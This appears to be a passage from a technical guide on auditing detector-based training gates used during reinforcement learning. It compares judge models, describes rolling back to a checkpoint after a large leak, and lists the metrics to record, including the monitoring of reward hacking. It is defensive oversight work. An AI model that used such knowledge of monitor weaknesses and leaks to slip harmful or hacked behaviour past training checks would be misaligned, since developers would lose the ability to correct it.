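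Replacing the judge with a more capable one may still help. The four judges that Wong and colleagues compared were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen3 235B.

Repairing the gate doesn't undo what the model has already learned from the leak. If an audit finds a large leak during reinforcement learning, the safest response is to stop, return to the last checkpoint with an acceptable audit, and repair the gate before continuing. The developer should decide how large a leak triggers this rollback before the run starts, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad result.

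### What to record at each checkpoint

Dobi and colleagues store the sampled items, their weights and the versions of the model and instructions that produced each label, so that they can investigate a change later. *hacktrace* tracks detection quality, the cost of monitoring, and how many honest, correct solutions remain. For a training gate, a short record could contain:

- the versions of the model, detector and labelling instructions, with the threshold or weighting rule;
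- the share of examples flagged, the total weight removed, and the scores of a fixed set of known benign and harmful examples;
- the number of kept and flagged examples labelled in each score band, with their sampling weights;
- the estimated leak, TPR and FPR, each with an interval, and separate results for each known kind of harm;
- the error rates of the judge that supplied the labels;
- the results of a detector or test that played no part in training;
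- the number of honest, correct solutions that the gate kept, and the cost of the audit;
- any change to the gate, and the reason for it.
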